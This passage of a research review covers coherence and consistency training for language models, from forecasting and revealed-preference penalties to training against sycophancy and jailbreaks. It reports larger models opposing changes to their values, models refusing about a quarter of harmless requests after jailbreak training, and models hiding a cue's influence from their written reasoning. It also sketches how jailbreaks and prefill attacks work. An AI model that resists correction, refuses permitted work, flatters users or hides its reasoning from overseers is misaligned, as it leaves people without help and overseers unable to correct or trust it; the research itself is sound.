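The trained model was about as accurate as the original model asked once, and better calibrated on all three tests. However, each test had only 100 or 200 questions, and on TinyMMLU, seeds without training gave an even lower calibration error. Without seeds (the second row), the long lists produced much less accurate answers than a single question did, which casts doubt on the idea that the belief a model settles on is its true one. Kim and colleagues describe the martingale property as only a necessary condition for Bayesian reasoning, and caution that reducing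 drift does not guarantee good calibration. For example, a model that always gives the same wrong answer with complete certainty doesn't drift at all, but it is badly calibrated.

Deductive closure training has a precedent in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023), which also trained models on their own predictions to make them more coherent. The models were first trained from scratch on an artificial language whose only sentences state the order of two objects out of 200, which is simple enough to check every inference. Their credences were incoherent even though the training texts were consistent. The models then wrote texts of their own and trained on them, with no penalty for incoherence, and their credences gradually became more coherent. When Betz and Richardson introduced a new fact, continued self-training spread its consequences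 to related beliefs. In their 2022 experiments, the models' texts had sometimes included sentences that the models disbelieved at the time. This suggests that the improvement came from drawing out implications and not just from repeating beliefs.

### Training forecasters

Forecasting is a natural use for coherence training, because outcomes arrive late and each one reveals little about the right probability. If an event with a 60% chance happens, a forecast of 100% scores best on that question. Over many similar events, 60% would score best, but many events have few close parallels. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, warn that training on outcomes can therefore push forecasts towards 0% and 100%, whether or not the reasoning supports such confidence.

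They propose extra rewards for predictions on related questions. A model that predicts the winner of an election might also have to predict who will lead the October polls. They reason that a model that understands the election should give answers that fit together, while a lucky guess would be right only once. They don't test this. Much of the extra reward would come from checking the related predictions against what happened, so the method adds labels as well as a demand for coherence. Their practical evidence is that the winning system in a forecasting competition also asked about neighbouring possibilities. When the question was whether the economy would first shrink in autumn, for example, it also asked about summer and winter. This is weak evidence because it comes from one system, which may have had other advantages. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using arbitrage profit directly as a reward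 for a whole set of answers. This needs no outcomes and no second model to judge the answers, but they don't test it either.

Outcome training can improve coherence without any such reward. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles and 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. On the news questions, the model named an answer and gave its probability q. It earned 1 point for a correct answer, plus a version of the Brier score:

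1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, −q² if it is wrong

With the Brier part alone, the model learned a kind of trivial solution, answering "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. The extra point for a correct answer reduced this to about 4%.

They then applied the ten checks of Paleka and colleagues to questions about events up to 2028. The table shows the average arbitrage violation for some of the checks.

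| Check | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Conditional probability | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| P or Q | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| All ten combined | 0.031 | 0.026 |

Violations fell by about 15% overall. (The paper's main text gives 44%, which doesn't match its detailed results.) On a second measure, they fell by only 4%. Training on outcomes should reduce violations somewhat, because true probabilities are coherent and better forecasts should be closer to them. But violations of the negation rule became 46% worse. The model may have learned to give lower probabilities in general, which would make the rule for "and" easier to satisfy but make a claim and its negation add up to less than 1. This is speculative, since the averages don't show the direction of the errors.

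Dragonevskiy's controls had the same problem. Training on facts alone made them more accurate but worse at negation. The arbitrage penalty reduced negation errors more than any other kind, and checking for them requires only one extra question. A useful next experiment would therefore add a negation penalty to outcome training on the scale Chandak and colleagues used, and measure whether the forecasts become more accurate as well as more coherent.

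## Can preferences be penalised for incoherence, and would that make goals better?

No label can establish which option a model should prefer, so the penalty Andrews proposes for preferences applies only to choices that no stable preference could explain. It relies on representation theorems, decision-theory results of the form "behaviour obeys certain axioms if and only if some objective explains it". In de Finetti's theorem, for example, the objective is a probability distribution. If a model's choices pass all the checks in a representation theorem about preferences, at least one utility function (a numerical score for each option) explains them all, whereas a hand-picked list of checks can always miss an inconsistency.

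### Afriat's theorem

Afriat's theorem, from 1967, needs only a finite list of purchases and their prices, whereas many representation theorems require the agent's preference in every conceivable comparison. If a shopper bought bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y, she revealed that she likes x at least as much as y. If y would have cost less than she spent, she must like x strictly more, assuming that more is always better, because she could have bought y and something extra. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) says that these comparisons must never form a cycle that includes a strict preference. Afriat proved that purchases obey GARP exactly when some utility function makes each of them the best the shopper could afford.

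Suppose an agent has an income of 10 to spend on two goods. At prices (1, 2) it buys the bundle (2, 4), and at prices (2, 1) it buys (4, 2). Each purchase costs 10, but the other bundle would have cost only 8 at the same prices, so the agent must prefer the bundle it bought each time. No utility function can rank each bundle above the other. A trader could buy each bundle when it costs 8 and sell it to the agent for 10 at the other prices, gaining 4 in total.

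Andrews turns GARP into a penalty using the critical cost efficiency index. The index relaxes the test by counting x as preferred to y only if y would have cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent on x. It is the largest e at which the purchases pass the test. In the example, both comparisons disappear once e falls below 0.8, so the index is 0.8 and the penalty is 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. This means, roughly, that the agent could be wasting a fifth of its money through inconsistency.

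The index can equal 1 even when the purchases violate GARP. This happens if one of the rejected bundles in a circle would have cost exactly the whole budget, because the slightest reduction in e then breaks the circle. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids such ties. Indices based on the trader's profit don't have this problem, but they can jump when a purchase changes slightly, which makes them awkward to train on.

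This penalty also has trivial solutions. An agent that spends its whole income on the first good, whatever the prices, incurs no penalty. The penalty would therefore need to be combined with other training signals, which is how Andrews presents it. Nobody has yet reported training a language model on it. The closest evidence Andrews cites is work by Aguiar and Kashaev, who fine-tuned a time-series model on artificial purchases that obey GARP. The model became much better at predicting consumers' choices. This suggests that GARP helps predict what shoppers buy, but it is little evidence about whether a model's own preferences can become more coherent.

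### Joining beliefs to preferences

A model can have coherent credences and consistent preferences but ignore its credences when it makes decisions. Echenique and Saito devised a test for this in 2015. The agent divides a budget among tickets, each of which pays out if a particular outcome occurs. It passes if a single probability distribution and a single concave utility function for money can explain all its purchases. Concave means that each extra unit of money adds no more utility than the one before, so the agent never seeks risk for its own sake.

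For example, suppose an agent has 10 to spend, and a ticket on rain costs 2 while a ticket on dry weather costs 1. It buys four rain tickets and two dry ones. Later, when the prices have switched and it has only 5 to spend, it buys one rain ticket and two dry ones. These purchases obey GARP, because the first bundle would have cost 8 the second time, more than the agent had. But an agent with concave utility buys more of a ticket that costs twice as much only if it thinks that outcome is at least twice as likely. The first purchase therefore implies that the agent thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second implies the reverse.

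The full test looks for any chain of comparisons that leads to such a conflict, which a linear program can find. Andrews makes the test gradual by counting a comparison only if the larger quantity, multiplied by e, still exceeds the smaller one. In the example, the larger quantities are twice the smaller ones, so the conflict disappears at e = 0.5 and the penalty is 0.5. At fixed prices, this penalty changes smoothly as long as the agent buys some of every ticket. An existing alternative changes only when the order of the quantities changes, so it would give training no gradient.

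Andrews found no published use of this test on language models, but describes related work by Yamin and colleagues. They asked models for probabilities during decision tasks and found that these probabilities did not fully explain the models' choices. A penalty on stated probabilities alone, like Dragonevskiy's, might therefore leave a model's decisions unchanged.

### How coherent are models' preferences now?

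In the first tests, GPT-3.5's choices looked more consistent than people's. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave the model sets of 25 budget problems in four areas: risky assets, payments now or in a month, sharing with a stranger, and food. Its average efficiency index was at least 0.997 in every area, while people given the same problems averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. The model also bought less of a good when its price rose, so its high scores did not come from a trivial solution.

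Chen and colleagues then stated how many points one unit cost, instead of how many units one point would buy. The budgets were the same, but the model's average scores fell to between 0.70 and 0.90. Offering a menu of 11 bundles also lowered them, to between 0.78 and 0.91. People's scores fell too, but by less. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but the result still warns that a nearly perfect score in one format may be a poor guide to the score in another.

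Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested preferences about the state of the world. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to make this formula fit the choices as well as possible:

P(model picks x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

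Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The better the formula fits, the more the model behaves as if it had a single scale of value. The formula fit larger models better. The largest models' preferences were circular in under 1% of triples, compared with 25% for random choices. When Mazeika and colleagues asked the largest models open-ended questions, the models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

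A formula can fit a fixed set of choices and still fail to predict new ones. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this objection in *Incoherent Values?*. They turned each of 100 outcomes of the same kind into a seven-step ladder, running from worst to best. A ladder might describe a recession that gets milder at every step. They compared each step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers a mild recession to some other event, it should choose an even milder recession at least as often. A series of seven win rates passed only if the rate never fell from one step to the next.

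On average, 59.5% of the series passed. But when models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so most failures were conflicts between a model's choices rather than disagreements about which step was better. The table shows the pass rate for the models tested with reasoning both on and off.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
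| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Size made no consistent difference, since GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 in both columns. Reasoning greatly improved every GPT-5.4 model but made GLM-4.5-Hybrid worse.

This test is strict, because one extra loss in 20 comparisons can make a whole series fail. Most of the dips were probably small, since curves that never reverse direction could account for about 93% of the variation in win rates. A flat series also passes, as when a model prefers every step of a ladder to the other statement. Opus 4.6, which also wrote the ladders, had unusually flat series, and this may have helped it get the highest score.

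The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Three outcomes picked at random from 500 usually differ a lot in value, so even an imprecise ranking rarely produces circular preferences. Neighbouring steps on a ladder differ much less, so the same imprecision becomes visible. The models seem to have only a rough scale of value. Ajavi and colleagues suggest using their test as a reward to make models more coherent, but they have not tried it.

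### Erratic and systematic errors

Whether such training would improve a model's conduct depends on why the model goes wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models attempt the same tasks many times and divided their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It compares repeated attempts at one task, so it differs from the coherence of a set of related answers.

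Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A model that is right on half its attempts has an error of 0.5, of which 0.25 is bias and 0.25 is variance. A model that is right on nine attempts out of ten has an error of 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance. Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is therefore 50% for the first model and 90% for the second, although the second makes far fewer mistakes.

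Hägele and colleagues tested several models from 2025 on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance rather than bias. Even among repeated attempts at the same task, longer attempts were more erratic than shorter ones, though about as accurate. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were less erratic on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that advanced AI's failures at difficult tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, all the main tasks had a clear target, and the researchers expect bias to matter more where developers have trained a model on a badly specified objective.

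They also averaged several of one model's answers to each question. Averaging ten answers divided the variance by ten and left the bias unchanged, as expected in theory. A penalty on disagreement between answers would probably similarly pull the model towards its typical answer. That would prevent accidents in a model that usually does the right thing, but it would not correct a model whose typical behaviour is wrong.

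### From coherent to good

Representation theorems guarantee that some utility function explains a coherent agent's choices, but they don't restrict which function, and it can be a bad one. Mazeika and colleagues used their fitted utilities to calculate how much of one thing a model would trade for another. They found that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Such an exchange rate breaks no axiom, so a coherence penalty wouldn't change it. If a model's rate instead varied between ten to one and one to one, training could make it consistent at either rate or at one in between.

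Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models, which were more coherent, were more opposed to having their values changed in future. This is worrying, but the larger models were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion. We can't tell whether coherence caused either change, because larger models differ in many other ways.

The best argument for the penalty is that coherent values are easier to check and correct. Ajavi and colleagues argue that people can't rely on an agent whose choice in one situation doesn't help predict its choice in the next, even if each choice looks reasonable. Researchers could find the exchange rate between lives only because GPT-4o's choices were orderly enough to fit a utility function, and the same model might deny the preference if asked directly. Once the values are visible, developers can try to change them. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model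 to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations outside the training data. But the improvement came from the assembly's preferences, which had to be supplied from outside the model.

### Does coherence make a model goal-directed?

Some researchers worry that coherence would make AI more dangerous by making it goal-directed, meaning that it would consistently act to make certain outcomes more likely. The worry comes from money pumps, the chains of trades that drain money from an agent with circular preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) summarises the usual argument that only an agent that maximises expected utility can avoid every loss of this kind, so a sufficiently intelligent agent should become one.

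Shah replied in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches on the floor maximises a function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. An observer who knows only that an agent maximises expected utility therefore can't predict what it will do. Richard Ngo reached a broadly similar conclusion in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), though he described the issue as more complex.

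Even if Shah is right, the agent in the shopping example can fail the test because Afriat's theorem lets utility depend only on the goods in the bundle. Without that restriction, the agent could just enjoy buying more of whichever good is more expensive. Similarly, a traveller who pays for flights to Paris and back has not wasted her money if she wanted a holiday, but a test that recorded only where she ended up would count both fares as a loss. The designer of a coherence penalty therefore has to decide which differences between options matter. If the designer leaves out something the model is right to care about, training will penalise a good preference.

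Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour but argues that it can make some behaviour more likely. An observer can always invent a preference that makes an agent's behaviour coherent, but the agent's actual motives may still conflict. In one example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount to limit it to evenings. The user pays $6 a week for no more than the $5 membership offered. If the assistant wants its user to have money, it has a reason to change.

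According to Grace, the pressure to change can come from the agent itself, from its makers or from competition with more coherent agents. The agent will probably stay much the same but have less internal conflict. If it used to trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on about twelve rather than develop some unrelated desire. Because it wastes less, it will pursue its aims more effectively, which Grace thinks at least weakly increases the risk.

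In the comments on Grace's essay, the two sides agreed on a good deal. Shah accepted that an agent with weak goals, such as an occasional drive towards some outcome, has reason to pursue them more consistently, but objected to the earlier step from being intelligent to having any goals at all. Ngo went further, comparing utility to the health points of a character in a computer game, which obey neat theorems but would be a poor guide for designing an artificial liver. Nobody has yet explained what it means for a real agent to have a utility function inside it.

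A coherence penalty is calculated from choices alone, so it can be used without answering Ngo's question. But this also means that a low penalty would not show that a model has goals.

The penalty would supply one of the pressures Grace describes, which comes from an agent's makers. According to AI Impacts, an agent will reform without outside help only if it can detect its incoherence, stands to lose enough to make the problem a priority, wants to become coherent as a result, and can alter its own preferences. Training on a penalty makes these conditions unnecessary. The test finds the conflicts, λ sets how heavily they are penalised even if no trader ever exploits them, and the training algorithm changes the model regardless of its preferences. Ordinary training on tasks probably applies some of the same pressure already, since an agent that keeps undoing its own work completes fewer tasks.

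How far the effect would spread is much less clear. Training on shopping problems might only teach a model to shop consistently. Andrews also recommends giving the model a fixed role in each batch of questions and testing for consistency only within that role. A model could then pass every test as a doctor and as a banker while following a different utility function in each role. This is a realistic concern, because in a study by Wen that Andrews cites, giving models expert personas made their purchases substantially less consistent with GARP.

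### Weaker axioms

Expected utility theory may also demand too much, because it requires an agent to act on a single probability for each event. Suppose an agent knows that a coin is fair but knows almost nothing about event A. It would rather bet on the coin than bet either on A or against it. No single probability explains both preferences, because A and its negation would each have to be less than 50% likely. Economists call this ambiguity aversion.

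A theory by Gilboa and Schmeidler allows an agent to prefer a bet on a fair coin to both a bet on A and a bet against A. The agent keeps a set of probability distributions and judges each action by its lowest expected utility under any of them. If its probabilities for A range from 0.3 to 0.7, bets on and against A are each worth 0.3 in the worst case, while a bet on the coin is worth 0.5. Nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent if it pays at most 0.3 for a ticket on A and sells one for no less than 0.7. De Finetti's argument applies only to agents that buy and sell at the same price.

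This sort of caution may be desirable in a system that faces real uncertainty. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues found ambiguity aversion in language models, so a penalty based on the Echenique–Saito test might train it away. Tests of the weaker axioms also exist for finite lists of purchases, and researchers have applied them to people's investment choices. However, weaker axioms allow more behaviour, so a penalty based on them would miss more mistakes.

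Another axiom, completeness, says that an agent must either prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose a model has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome. If it were exactly indifferent, a small pay rise in Paris would make it prefer Paris. If its preferences are incomplete, it can prefer the higher-paid Paris job to the original one and still have no preference between either of them and Rome. It might then swap the higher-paid Paris job for Rome, and Rome for the original Paris job, leaving it worse off. An agent can avoid this money pump without ranking everything on a single scale, by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already given up.

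Mazeika and colleagues and Ajavi and colleagues both required models to answer "A" or "B", which left the models no way to express having no preference. Training on such tests would push a model towards ranking everything, including its own future values. A model with no preference between keeping its current values and letting its developers revise them would have no reason to resist the revision. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, larger models had more definite preferences and were more opposed to changes in their values, but the study did not test whether one caused the other.

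## How are language models trained to behave alike across framings?

Penalties on incoherent preferences are mostly still proposals. A simpler requirement is that a model respond the same way when someone changes a part of the prompt that shouldn't matter. Researchers have tested this on many language models, including one of Google's commercial models.

The training data consist of pairs of clean and wrapped prompts. A clean prompt contains only a request, such as a multiple-choice question. A wrapped prompt adds a cue to the same request, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A is wrong. A sycophantic model answers the clean prompt correctly but picks A on the wrapped one. The wrapped prompt can also be a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get forbidden answers out of a model. For example, a model may refuse a direct request for help with a bomb but give that help to a character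 in a story.

As in FixMatch, the clean response serves as a pseudo-label, so training can only spread what the model already does on clean prompts.

### Training on the clean response

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, described the basic method, known as BCT. First, the original model responds to the clean prompt, often after reasoning step by step. The researchers then add a cue that favours a randomly chosen option. Finally, they train the model to give its earlier response, y, to the wrapped prompt, using the ordinary loss for learning from examples:

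−ln p(y | wrapped prompt)

The formula compares two prompts only through the choice of y, which is a fixed target. The targets are real answers to different questions, so the model can't achieve a low loss by answering "A" to everything. Half the training examples paired ordinary instructions with the model's own responses, which required no labels, to limit drift from its original behaviour.

Chua and colleagues wanted a model's written reasoning to reflect its behaviour more accurately. When a cue sways a model, the reasoning usually defends the suggested answer without mentioning the cue. They trained GPT-3.5 on one kind of cue, in which the user suggests an answer, and tested it on new questions with nine kinds of cue. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when a cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and option order, it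 shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model received the same kind of training without cues.

| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square beside one option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
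| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and of the other eight by an average of 37%. The control reduced the effect of those eight by 12%, so it accounts for about a third of the 37%. BCT barely reduced the effect of option order, a cue that no prompt can leave out because the options must appear in some order.

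The model didn't become more consistent in general. Chua and colleagues also gave it ten paraphrases of each question, and its answers varied slightly more than before training, as did the control's. It seems to have learned the narrower skill of discounting a certain type of remark.

Ordinary accuracy fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as in the control. Accuracy fell further, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on unusual tasks that required the model to pay attention to a user's mistake and repeat it.

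### Matching internal activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried to make the model process the two prompts alike before it writes anything. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every piece of text has a list of numbers, called activations, that later layers build on. Activation consistency training, or ACT, minimises this distance:

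average over layers and positions of |h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)|²

Here h stands for the activations of the model being trained, and h₀ for those of the original model, which stay fixed. The average covers only the text at the end that both prompts share. Training became unstable when Irpan and colleagues included every position.

Before training, they tested whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on a wrapped prompt and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompt. The model then resisted the wrong suggestion on 86% of questions, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer raised the rate only to 65%, so ACT uses all layers.

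The table compares BCT and ACT on two larger models. The first two columns of results come from training against sycophancy, and the last two from separate training against jailbreaks. MMLU is the general knowledge test mentioned earlier.

| Model and training | Wrong suggestions resisted | MMLU accuracy | Jailbreaks that worked | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, none | 67.8% | 81.4% | 76.4% | 97.1% |
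| BCT | 79.5% | 82.3% | 11.0% | 89.4% |
| ACT | 80.1% | 83.3% | 56.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |

BCT was much stronger against jailbreaks, but the Gemini model trained with it refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in a test. The test had only about 100 of these requests, and all were written to look harmful, so typical users would see fewer refusals. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce the refusals, but they didn't test this.

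They also filtered the jailbreak data to keep only harmful requests that the model refused when clean but fulfilled when wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. The method therefore needs a person or another model to judge which responses to clean prompts are good enough to copy, though nobody has to write the answers.

A model's own responses can't be out of date, which is one advantage of training on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues trained it against sycophancy on answers from the much older GPT-3.5. The advantage was less clear for jailbreaks. After training on refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the previous version, 11.2% of jailbreaks succeeded, but the model still answered 87.5% of harmless requests.

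### MLP states and attention weights

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention lets every position draw information from earlier positions, and a small network called an MLP then processes each position separately. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, built a loss for each part. For the MLP, the loss at each position is

1 − cosine similarity of m(wrapped) and m₀(clean)

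where m is the list of numbers inside the MLP. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, whatever their size. For attention, the loss is

JSD( a₀(clean), a(wrapped) )

where a is the set of weights that determine how much each position draws on the others, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which other researchers used to compare answers to paraphrases. Both losses are averages over all layers and the text that the prompts share.

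Across five open models, attention training left 2% of the original bias on held-out sycophancy tests and MLP training left 19%. Both did better than BCT. Attention training and ACT also did best on jailbreaks, which conflicts with the results of Irpan and colleagues. Gautam and colleagues report that BCT changed the jailbreak success rate on Gemma 3 27B from 49% to 51%, while Irpan and colleagues report a drop from 76% to 11% with the same model and test collection. The studies used different training data and updated different sets of parameters, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

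Losses on internal states can fail when the activations they compare are already the same. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", and lets the model continue. A language model reads from left to right, so the request, which comes before those words, produces the same activations with or without them. This probably explains why Gautam and colleagues found that the internal losses contributed almost nothing to training. BCT, which trains the reply itself, removed the attack's effect in their test.

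Training on one kind of framing can also harm behaviour under another. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep Gemma 3 27B calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. It worked, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest the model learned to stay engaged under pressure, which is the wrong response to someone pressing for dangerous information. But BCT on jailbreaks more than halved the effect of sycophantic cues, although the training data contained no such cues.

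### Learning from the model's own responses

In BCT, the model practises on text that the original model wrote after clean prompts. In use, it has to continue its own text after a wrapped prompt, and an early sentence that gives in to the cue may lead somewhere that training never covered. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, therefore train on what the model writes now. The model responds to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy of the original, which receives the clean prompt, scores each word or part of a word in that response:

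ln p(word | wrapped prompt) − ln p₀(word | clean prompt)

Suppose the model gives the suggested answer "C" a probability of 0.6, and the frozen copy gives it 0.05. The difference between their log-probabilities is ln 12, about 2.5, so training makes "C" less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the difference is zero. The average of this difference over the model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the frozen copy.

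Across three models, the rate of sycophantic answers was 15.4% before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. To test jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained an attacker model against each defended model. On-policy training blocked about 99% of the attacks, compared with 87% for BCT. However, the paper's introduction gives 87% as the share of attacks that succeeded against BCT, so the size of the gap is uncertain. BCT also damaged some abilities, in one case lowering a mathematics score by 28 points, while on-policy training largely avoided such losses.

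Extra text in a prompt can also improve the response. Han and colleagues also gave the frozen copy a relevant safety fact and trained the model to respond the same way without it. The aim was to make models give warnings based on information they had already learned, without being asked. The method did at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning on all three models.

### Hiding the cue

BCT penalises every departure from the clean response, and the clean response never mentions a cue. A model could therefore learn to stop mentioning the cue while still following it. Anyone who reads the model's reasoning to check for problems would then find the cue's influence harder to detect.

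Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, looked for this effect in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They counted how often the response mentioned the cue on questions where the cue had switched the model to the suggested answer. BCT substantially reduced this rate in both models, for both the cue used in training and other cues. A control trained without cues showed no such drop.

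Their alternative is to match only how often the model does something. For each question, the model writes 128 responses to the clean prompt and 128 to the wrapped one. Let p be the share of wrapped responses that give the suggested answer, and p₀ the share of clean ones. Each wrapped response earns the reward

−(p − p₀)(T − p)

where T is 1 if that response gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose p is 40% and p₀ is 5%. A response that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6, or −0.21, and one that doesn't earns +0.14. Once the rates match, all rewards are zero. The reward never depends on the reasoning, so the model can say "the user prefers B, but the evidence favours C" without a penalty.

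On cues outside the training data, rate matching reduced cue-following as much as BCT in Llama and more than BCT in GPT-OSS-20B. The models mostly kept mentioning cues as often as before, although GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained cue less. Rate matching used 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but it needed over 16,000 sampled responses. The test questions were hard, and the models got at most about a quarter right. Some of the apparent switches must therefore have come from guessing, which makes it harder to tell when a cue influenced the answer.

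### When the cue is right

In most tests of these methods, the cue points to a wrong answer, so a model that ignores every cue gets a perfect score. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, also tested cues that point to the right answer. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,213 questions with each of four methods (BCT, ACT, attention training and rate matching). They wrote down most of their main predictions in advance.

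All four methods made the models follow the trained cue less when it was wrong. On Gemma, BCT and rate matching removed at least three quarters of the cue's effect, and the other two removed about half. The researchers also took questions that a model got wrong without a cue and added a cue for either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of cue more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less, and in most cases cues for the right answer lost slightly more influence than cues for a wrong one.

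This comparison is difficult for a model because, on a question it can't answer, it can hardly distinguish a right cue from a wrong one. It could still be selective across questions, by keeping its answer on subjects it handles well and following the cue on others. Gupta and colleagues tested this by comparing the influence of wrong cues on questions the model could answer (harmful influence) with that of right cues on questions it couldn't (useful influence). They counted a method as selective if it reduced useful influence by at most half as much as harmful influence. Averaged over several cue positions, every method reduced useful influence more than harmful influence on both models.

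The training data help explain this result. About 80% of the training cues named a wrong option. Even when a cue was correct, BCT trained the model to give its own clean answer, which often differed from the cue. For Gemma, this happened with 144 of the 239 correct cues, and in those cases training taught the model to reject a correct suggestion in favour of its own mistake.

Gupta and colleagues also tested cues in different positions. Every training cue came before the question, and the methods worked well whenever the test cue came before the answer options. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, ACT and attention training removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence. Rate matching on Llama was the least sensitive to position. Training BCT on cues in several positions helped with cues at the end of the prompt but did not make BCT more selective, and on Llama it halved the benefit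 for cues at the start.

Rate matching also led to a familiar trivial solution, in which the model gives the same answer to every question. This happened with Gemma at every learning rate the researchers first tried. Even in the final version, Gemma answered "D" to 54% of clean questions. Imran and colleagues had proposed an optional anchor that keeps the clean rates near their starting values, but judged it unnecessary in their own tests.

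One test of whether training had removed the mechanism behind cue-following used a small group of attention heads, parts of the model already known to carry cues to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values on the prompt without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. Training had mainly weakened the mechanism rather than removed it.

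These models were small and answered with a single letter, and their training included only one kind of cue. Larger models that reason before answering might be better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. But Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Tang and Khanna in which two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters also agreed less with correct suggestions after training on targets like BCT's.

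### Choosing what a model should ignore

Some changes to a prompt shouldn't affect the answer, such as translating a maths problem into another language. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026) used this fact to train models without labels. Their models translated 1,000 English maths problems into other languages and received more reward for answers that were common across all the languages. The accuracy of the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, rose from 55.2% to 76.9%. Training for agreement helped here because the model was already good at maths in several languages, and its better answers could carry over to the others.

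A user's remark is different, because it is sometimes evidence. Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The user says the second option is right. If users who make such remarks are right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other options, Bayes's theorem gives the second option a new probability of

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2/3) = 0.75

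The model should change its answer. But if it had started with a probability of 0.97 for the first option and 0.01 for the second, the same remark would raise the second only to about 0.11, and the model should keep its answer. If users are right only 25% of the time, no better than chance, the remark should change nothing. Consistency training teaches the model to act as if this last case held. Its cues usually point to a random or wrong option, so ignoring them is the best policy on the training data, but it may be a poor policy when a doctor suggests a diagnosis for her patient.

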